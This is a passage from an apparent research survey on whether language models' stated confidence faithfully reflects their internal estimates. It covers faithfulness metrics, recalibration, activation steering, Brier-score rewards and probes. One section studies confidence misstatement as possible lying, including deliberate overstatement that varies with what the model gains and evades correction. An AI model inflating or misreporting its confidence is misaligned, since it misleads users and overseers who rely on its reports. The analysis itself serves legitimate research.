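The procedure treats B and C as different faults, but a widely used definition would call both unfaithful. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response by how closely the confidence it expresses matches the model's own. For a response with $n$ assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$:

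$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{dec}$ is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion from its wording alone. The model's confidence, $\text{conf}$, is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the assertion. If a model flatly states that someone was born in 1961, and 12 of 20 repeated answers do not contradict this, decisiveness is 1, confidence is 0.6 and faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had added that it was unsure, and readers took this to mean 60%, faithfulness would be 1.

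The GPT and Gemini models of the time did badly, scoring between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt when every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. The best result from any prompt was 0.70.

The best argument for requiring the values to match is that readers take them literally. Someone who sees "95%" takes it to mean 95%, even if an engineer with a table could convert it back to 60%. The definition also requires the model to express only the confidence it has. Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy theories that is very sure of a false claim. Calibration would require it to hedge, which would misrepresent its own state. Under their definition it should sound sure, and the fault lies in what it learned. The later paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls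 such errors "honest mistakes". Model A's overconfidence is an error of this kind.

The opposing view is that a report is faithful if it carries information about the internal magnitude. A thermometer that always reads three degrees high still reports the temperature, and we don't accuse a person who calls 100 dots "fifty" of misreporting what they saw. A more technical argument for this view is that activations alone do not fix a scale for an internal magnitude, so it makes sense to ask whether the stated number depends on the magnitude in a regular way, but not whether the two are equal.

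Applied to the three models, the two views give very different scores.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness by matching values | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation between internal estimate and stated number | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing stated values with internal ones barely separates Model B, whose every estimate a reader could recover, from Model C, whose numbers only reflect the user's tone. Rank correlation separates them completely but gives B a perfect score despite its inflated numbers. *MetaFaith* (2025) sensibly reports both kinds of measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applies a coarser standard to its example answers, describing them as well aligned when expressed and internal confidence are both high or both low, with 50% as an example of the dividing line. Nearly all of B's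 and C's answers would meet this standard.

Yona and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by measuring internal confidence from repeated answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the gap by how much the answers vary when the question is repeated. With this approach, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again.

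But that probability depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. When Sarfati and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0, the average share of forecasts that agreed with the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while average stated confidence stayed near 50%. By this definition, the model's stated confidence went from too low to too high, even though its parameters hadn't changed. Researchers who use this definition should therefore compare models at the temperature people use in practice.

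The gap between a model's hedging and its confidence can also be small when the hedging doesn't report that confidence. Yona and colleagues warn in their later paper that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question names something obscure. Since models tend to be unsure about obscure things, its hedges would usually match its confidence even though they didn't depend on it. They therefore call for causal tests, which the fourth step provides.

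It seems best to keep "unfaithful" for numbers that depend mainly on something other than the internal magnitude, and to call Model B's fault a distortion, because one conversion curve can repair B's numbers but not C's. This distinction is useful only if the curve is stable, and it may not be. The models that Dai and Wang tested bunched their ratings more tightly when the scale started at 60, and the models in the tone experiment gave less informative ratings after one irrelevant sentence. If the curve changes with every prompt and no reader can know which curve applies, a distortion misleads people as badly as an unfaithful report.

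### Numbers that answer a different question

A stated number may differ from an internal magnitude because it doesn't report that magnitude. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* argues that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit. If so, a model that writes 90% may be reporting that readiness accurately.

Such a number is arguably not unfaithful, because a report can only be judged against the question it answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks a model both how confident it is of defending each answer if challenged and how likely the answer is to be correct. A lawyer might reasonably say 90% to the first question and 40% to the second. Questions about quantities can also be ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a question about an unknown value may ask for a best guess, an expected value or a set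 of probabilities, and that the definition of honesty has to change accordingly. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to 10, 30% to 20 and 20% to 60. Its best guess is 10, and its expected value is 23. Either could be an honest answer, depending on the question, but it would look wrong when compared with a probe fitted to the other.

The opposing argument is that the user's understanding matters more than the origin of the number. A percentage after the word "confidence" has a public meaning, and a prompt that defines it as the chance of being right rules out any other. A model that reports its readiness to commit instead has presented one quantity as another, whatever its training was meant to produce. This argument is convincing when the prompt is explicit, as in the forecasting study, and much weaker when a prompt only asks "How confident are you?" Researchers can test for ambiguity by asking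 separately about the chance of being right and the readiness to commit. If the two replies differ and each follows its own internal measure, the original number was ambiguous rather than unfaithful.

Even an explicit request for the chance of being right is a question about the world, so a model need not answer it by reporting one internal signal. A person who feels 90% sure, but knows that such feelings are right only 70% of the time, should say 70%. A model that made the same correction would score lower on faithfulness if researchers compared its number with the uncorrected signal. A fairer interpretation is that the corrected figure is also an internal estimate, formed later and from more information, and that the researchers measured the wrong one. But this defence needs evidence that the later estimate exists, because otherwise it could excuse any mismatch.

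### Misstating confidence without lying

None of the three models is necessarily lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it is true. Model A believes its numbers, in so far as a model believes anything. The other two state numbers that differ from their estimates, but that difference alone does not meet the definition.

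Belief comes in degrees. Marsili (2018), in *Lying and certainty*, proposes that a lie requires the speaker to think the assertion more likely false than true. By this standard, a model that internally estimates a 60% chance that its answer is right does not lie about the answer when it asserts it flatly, however overconfident it sounds. The statement "I am 95% confident" is a separate assertion, about the model itself. To believe that this statement is false, the model would need to represent its own confidence as well as estimate whether the answer is right. An estimate of 60% can influence what a model writes without the model representing that its confidence is 60%.

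Intention is harder still to establish, because training may simply have favoured high numbers. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that human raters prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences produces confident wording whether or not the model has grounds for it. DeVilling compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, where the speaker is indifferent to the truth rather than trying to hide it, as a liar does. The comparison suits Model C, whose number is unrelated to its estimate, better than Model B, whose number rises and falls with its estimate.

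There is still a serious argument for calling all such misstatements dishonest. Yona and colleagues describe faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty, meaning that one represents one's state of knowledge accurately. Researchers can test what a model writes against that standard, and developers can be held to it, without a theory of the model's intentions. But the standard puts a fixed distortion and a deliberate deception in the same category, although they call for different responses. A conversion curve corrects a fixed distortion, whereas a model that deceives on purpose could change its numbers once it learned of the curve.

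Deliberate overstatement would also be hard to detect from a model's answers alone. *Lying more or less* argues that a lie told with partial belief is easier to deny than one told with outright disbelief, and an inflated percentage is even easier to deny, since one wrong answer given at 95% confidence doesn't prove that the confidence was inflated. To find evidence of a lie, researchers would have to hold the question and the internal estimate constant and vary only whether the model gains from being believed. If the stated number rose when the model stood to gain, and the activations showed that the model still represented its lower confidence while writing the higher figure, lying would be a reasonable description.

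## Correcting the stated number, and what a correction shows

A developer who wants better confidence levels can change the finished number, the step that writes it, the estimate behind it, or the model as a whole. Changes later in this list can fix more faults. But a better number does not by itself show what was wrong with the old one, because the correction may have changed what the number is based on.

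### Recalibration after the fact

The least invasive correction adjusts the model's stated confidence without changing the model. Researchers mark a set of answers as right or wrong and fit a curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right.

Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls. It starts with the share of right answers at each stated number. Wherever a higher number has a lower share than the one before it, the method merges the two groups. Temperature scaling fits a single constant $T$. It converts the stated confidence $R$ to log-odds, divides by $T$ and converts back:

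$$R' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{R}{1-R}\right)$$

If $T$ is more than 1, every number moves towards 50%. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers at each of four confidence levels, and $T$ is 5, which is close to the best-fitting value.

| Stated | Right | After isotonic regression | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 45% | 54% |
| 80% | 40% | 45% | 57% |
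| 90% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 95% | 75% | 75% | 64% |

Temperature scaling keeps the four levels distinct but can't move any of them below 50%, so the corrected confidence for answers stated at 80% is still well above their true accuracy. Platt scaling removes this limit by multiplying the log-odds by one fitted constant and adding another.

None of these methods can recover the correct ranking of answers when the stated numbers don't preserve it. Each method turns a given stated number into one new number, so answers that were all stated at 95% stay tied. A curve that never falls also can't rank the answers stated at 70% above those stated at 80%, even though the 70% answers were right more often. Isotonic regression can only give both groups the same number.

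Recalibration can therefore correct for a miscalibrated internal estimate or a distorted mapping from that estimate to the stated number, but not for an unfaithful report that carries no information about correctness. It suits Eternis-Forecaster 8B, whose stated probabilities ranked forecasts as well as Sarfati and colleagues' probe did.

Recalibration needs marked answers, and it also needs new questions to resemble the ones it was fitted on. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted an isotonic curve to Qwen3 14B's confidence on trivia questions. On new trivia questions, calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.013, while AUROC stayed at 0.825. They applied the same curve to three other sets of factual questions, where the model was right 26% of the time, compared with 73% on trivia. The error there fell only from 0.542 to 0.274, because a curve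 fitted on questions the model mostly gets right gives too much confidence on questions it mostly gets wrong.

A low calibration error after recalibration is also weak evidence about the original signal, because even a constant can be recalibrated to a low error. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of an entropy-based signal from 0.629 to 0.025. The better of two probes had an error of 0.125 before any such fitting.

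### Reading an estimate and steering the number to match

Miao and Ungar correct the number while the model writes it. In the first stage, their accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of the question, and isotonic regression converts the probe's output to a probability, which becomes the target for that question.

The second stage finds the steering strength that will produce the target. On a separate set of questions, the researchers try strengths from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1 and record the average stated confidence at each. This gives a curve $f$ from strength to confidence. For a new question with target $c$, they read the curve backwards:

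$$\alpha = f^{-1}(c)$$

They steer the model at this strength while it states its confidence, repeat this 50 times, and average the results. The model solves the problem in a separate run, without steering.

The table gives calibration errors on mathematics problems. SteerConf, the comparison method, combines confidence ratings from prompts that range from cautious to confident, without changing the activations.

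| Model | Original stated confidence | SteerConf | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, and steering can do more than recalibration. Because its target comes from the probe, it can assign different numbers to answers that the model would have given the same number. In principle, it can correct the number regardless of which of the three faults caused the error.

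The same feature makes it doubtful that the corrected number is the model's own report. Steering at strength $f^{-1}(c)$ produces a stated confidence of $c$ on average, whatever the model would otherwise have written. If the researchers had used an unrelated number as the target, such as tomorrow's chance of rain, the model would have stated that instead.

The target comes from the model in the sense that the probe reads the model's activations. The corrected number would be the model's own estimate if the probe read one that the model had already formed. But the probe may construct its estimate from facts about the question, and its scale comes from answers the researchers marked. In that case, the corrected number is better described as the researchers' estimate, stated by the model.

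Miao and Ungar conclude that the original problem was "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The correction's success does not support this, because the correction would also have worked in a model that had no estimate of its accuracy, as long as its activations showed how hard each question was. Miao and Ungar also do not compare the correction with two simple alternatives: showing the user the probe's number directly, and recalibrating the original stated confidence.

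The procedure needs graded answers, many repeated ratings and access to the model's activations. It can also fail if steering has too little effect. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, changing the steering strength from −0.75 to +0.75 raised average confidence only from 46% to 68%, so a target of 10% might be out of reach. When the researchers steered the model while it was also solving the problem, its accuracy fell as the steering grew stronger.

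### Longer reasoning before the rating

Reasoning can change the estimate itself. A model that writes down several possible answers before choosing one can use them when it rates its confidence.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model on 270 questions, mostly factual or mathematical. If the model finished reasoning early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue until it had used a fixed number of tokens. The model then stated its answer and its confidence. For comparison, they computed the semantic entropy of ten short answers, which together took about as many tokens as one response with 200 tokens of reasoning. The table shows each measure's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

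| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | Semantic entropy of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Fact | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, accuracy hardly changed (51% without reasoning and 53% with it), so better answers explain little of the improvement in the ratings. With longer reasoning, the AUROC for all questions rose above 0.80.

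Podolak and Verma describe this as better calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, 63% of the answers were right. Average confidence was about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, or roughly 89% overall, still 26 points too high. Longer reasoning improved the ranking of answers by confidence but left average confidence too high, so it would combine well with recalibration.

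They also draw the stronger conclusion that the model has no internal confidence to report until it has explored alternatives in writing. As evidence, they had GPT-4o mini read the DeepSeek model's reasoning and predict its final answer. GPT-4o mini's uncertainty detected the DeepSeek model's errors almost as well as the DeepSeek model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.85).

The reasoning therefore contains enough information to produce a good rating. The activations may already have contained some of that information before the reasoning began, since the experiment never examined them and Gemma 3 27B stored a confidence signal after its answer without any written reasoning. The reader's success is also less surprising because the prompt told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. In one example, the model wrote that its confidence was high.

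Miao and Ungar claim that solving a problem and rating it in the same response harms the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so their claim does not contradict the other study. Together, the two studies suggest that it is better to ask for the rating last.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence then has no effect on the score, and a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer the model knew.

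Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is:

$$\text{reward} = z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the reward is $1-(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore:

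$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the honest probability, $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score also makes $p$ the best number to state, but it lacks this second property because its penalty has no upper limit. The table compares expected rewards when researchers add each score to the point for a right answer.

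| Chance of being right | Brier, states the honest probability | Brier, states 95% | Logarithmic, states the honest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.52 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Under the logarithmic score, but not the Brier reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do better to write an answer certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence.

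Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary training, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either. Outside HotpotQA, the RLCR model still often gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

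The reward mattered more than the written analysis. The RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis, and the ordinary model's error fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to write one.

#### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

The calculation shows what a perfectly trained model would do, but not what happens during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that while a model is overconfident, improving its accuracy and calibration pulls the training in opposing directions. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for calibration.

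They trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of competition and other problems. DCPO reduced average calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with an accuracy of 60.8%. Their version of RLCR had a similar error (0.139) but an accuracy of 56.5%. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, RLCR answered 32.8% correctly, compared with 40.0% after ordinary training. Across all five sets, the difference between RLCR and ordinary training was less than one point. DCPO's higher accuracy is therefore a better argument for it than any large loss of accuracy from RLCR.

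DCPO does not reward stating the honest probability. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which blends the result of one attempt with the share of right answers among eight attempts. Suppose the two have equal weight, and the model is right 60% of the time but can't tell which attempts are right. The target is 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. Stating the more common target gives the smallest average penalty, so the model does best by stating 80%. If it is right 30% of the time, it does best by stating 15%.

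With the group's share alone as the target, the best number to state would be the model's honest estimate. But that version had a larger average error (0.209) than the blend. The blend favours low numbers, which may have helped on the hardest sets, where the model was wrong most of the time.

### Teaching a model to state a measured confidence

Developers can also compute a confidence level for each training question and teach the model to write it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, from April 2026, tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target, from 5% confidence for none right to 95% for ten. Although the title mentions only self-consistency, or agreement among the answers, the targets also depend on an answer key, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5%.

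The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%. The model learned to write high numbers regardless of the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The preregistered rules required the study to stop.

An unplanned second attempt used all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance, so the improvement depended on matching each target to its question. But the model now almost always stated 5% or 95%, because 85% of the questions had ten right answers or none. The training corrected much of the ranking, but the percentages themselves were still inaccurate. Answers stated at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those stated at 5% were right 22% of the time.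 Accuracy was again more than seven points below that of the original model.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) trains a probe to predict correctness from activations after the answer, then trains a second predictor to estimate that probe's output from activations before the answer. On factual questions, the average calibration error was 0.104 for the probe after the answer, 0.133 for the second predictor, and 0.161 for an ordinary probe before the answer. The second predictor also worked on other question sets of the same kind, but much less well when moved to a different domain, such as from facts to mathematics.

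This is useful for deciding, before generating an answer, whether a question needs a search or a stronger model. But the predictor is separate from the language model, so it doesn't change the stated number or correct any of the three faults in what a user reads.

Xi and colleagues go further and train a model to state a probe's reading. They had Qwen3 14B answer trivia questions with written reasoning, scored each response with a correctness probe, and replaced the stated confidence with that score. In one response, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence, which the researchers changed to 66%. They then trained the base version of the same model on the edited responses.

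On the three other question sets, calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Training on unedited responses left the error at 0.522, so the drop came from the new numbers. Training on targets based on the share of right answers gave a higher error, 0.227, even though those targets were closer to the model's true accuracy on the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend on information already in the activations.

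The method could not repair confident misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong multiple-choice option regardless of the order, the probe's average confidence in that option was still 67%. Teaching the model to state what a probe reads from its activations will not help if the activations do not mark the answer as wrong.

### Calibration without a readout

A Brier reward depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so a model can raise its reward by using any information that predicts the outcome, whether or not it previously used that information as an estimate of confidence. A model that correctly answers 40% of medical questions and 80% of geography questions could learn to state those percentages as its confidence in each subject. Its stated numbers would be perfectly calibrated, even if they did not reflect an internal magnitude that distinguished easy medical questions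 from hard ones.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer found evidence of something similar in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026). They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On new topics, the trained models' predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with their true accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence they stated before training.

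They then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Output consistency was how strongly its probability was concentrated on any option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. A model that puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of three others has high consistency (0.88) but an accuracy of only 0.01.

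On arithmetic questions close to the training data, Qwen3.5 9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Across all the models and question sets, confidence followed consistency more closely as the questions became less like the training data.

Yax and colleagues interpret the first pattern as knowledge of the model's past performance, which an outside observer could also learn, and the second as a reading of the model's own state. On this interpretation, confidence was best calibrated where it was least like a readout of that state. The consistency signal generalised better, but it can't detect confidently wrong answers.

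The trained confidence in this experiment came from a probe attached to an adapted copy of the model, and that copy could no longer answer questions. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of what a network can learn from training on outcomes, but only indirect evidence of how a model trained with RLCR produces its stated number.

Other results differ on how much information was available before training. In Gemma 3 4B, the best probe on the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the 0.774 the stated number reached after training, so training could have exposed information that was already there. But on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that a probe on the ordinarily trained model scored 0.55, while RLCR's stated confidence scored 0.69. RLCR may have created a better estimate, although their probe read only the last layer and could have missed an estimate in an earlier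 one.

### Testing a model before and after training

To find out what training changed, researchers would need to measure the internal magnitude before and after training. Both versions of the model should rate the same fixed answers, because training can change which answers a model gives. The measure should also have a scale that doesn't depend on fitting it to correctness, because a correctness probe refitted after training would be calibrated in both versions and could hide a change in the estimate.

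Researchers would then alter the original magnitude in the trained model, keep the question and answer the same, and see whether the stated number changes with it.

| What training did | Internal magnitude after training | Stated number when researchers alter the magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the response mapping | Same as before | Changes to match |
| Improved the internal estimate | Better calibrated | Changes to match |
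| Gave the number another source | Same as before | Hardly changes |

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) carries out part of this test by comparing the geometry of a model's activations before and after training it to state calibrated confidence. Calibration improved greatly, but the geometry stayed almost the same at every layer. Training the model instead to write a special marker when it was uncertain changed the later layers considerably.

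The first result fits a repaired response mapping, since a small change in how the model chooses a numeral could leave most of its activations intact. It also fits a new source for the stated number, since one direction out of thousands can begin to carry a subject's average accuracy to that number while the overall geometry stays nearly the same. As with fine-tuning on number comparisons, only altering the magnitude itself would distinguish these explanations.
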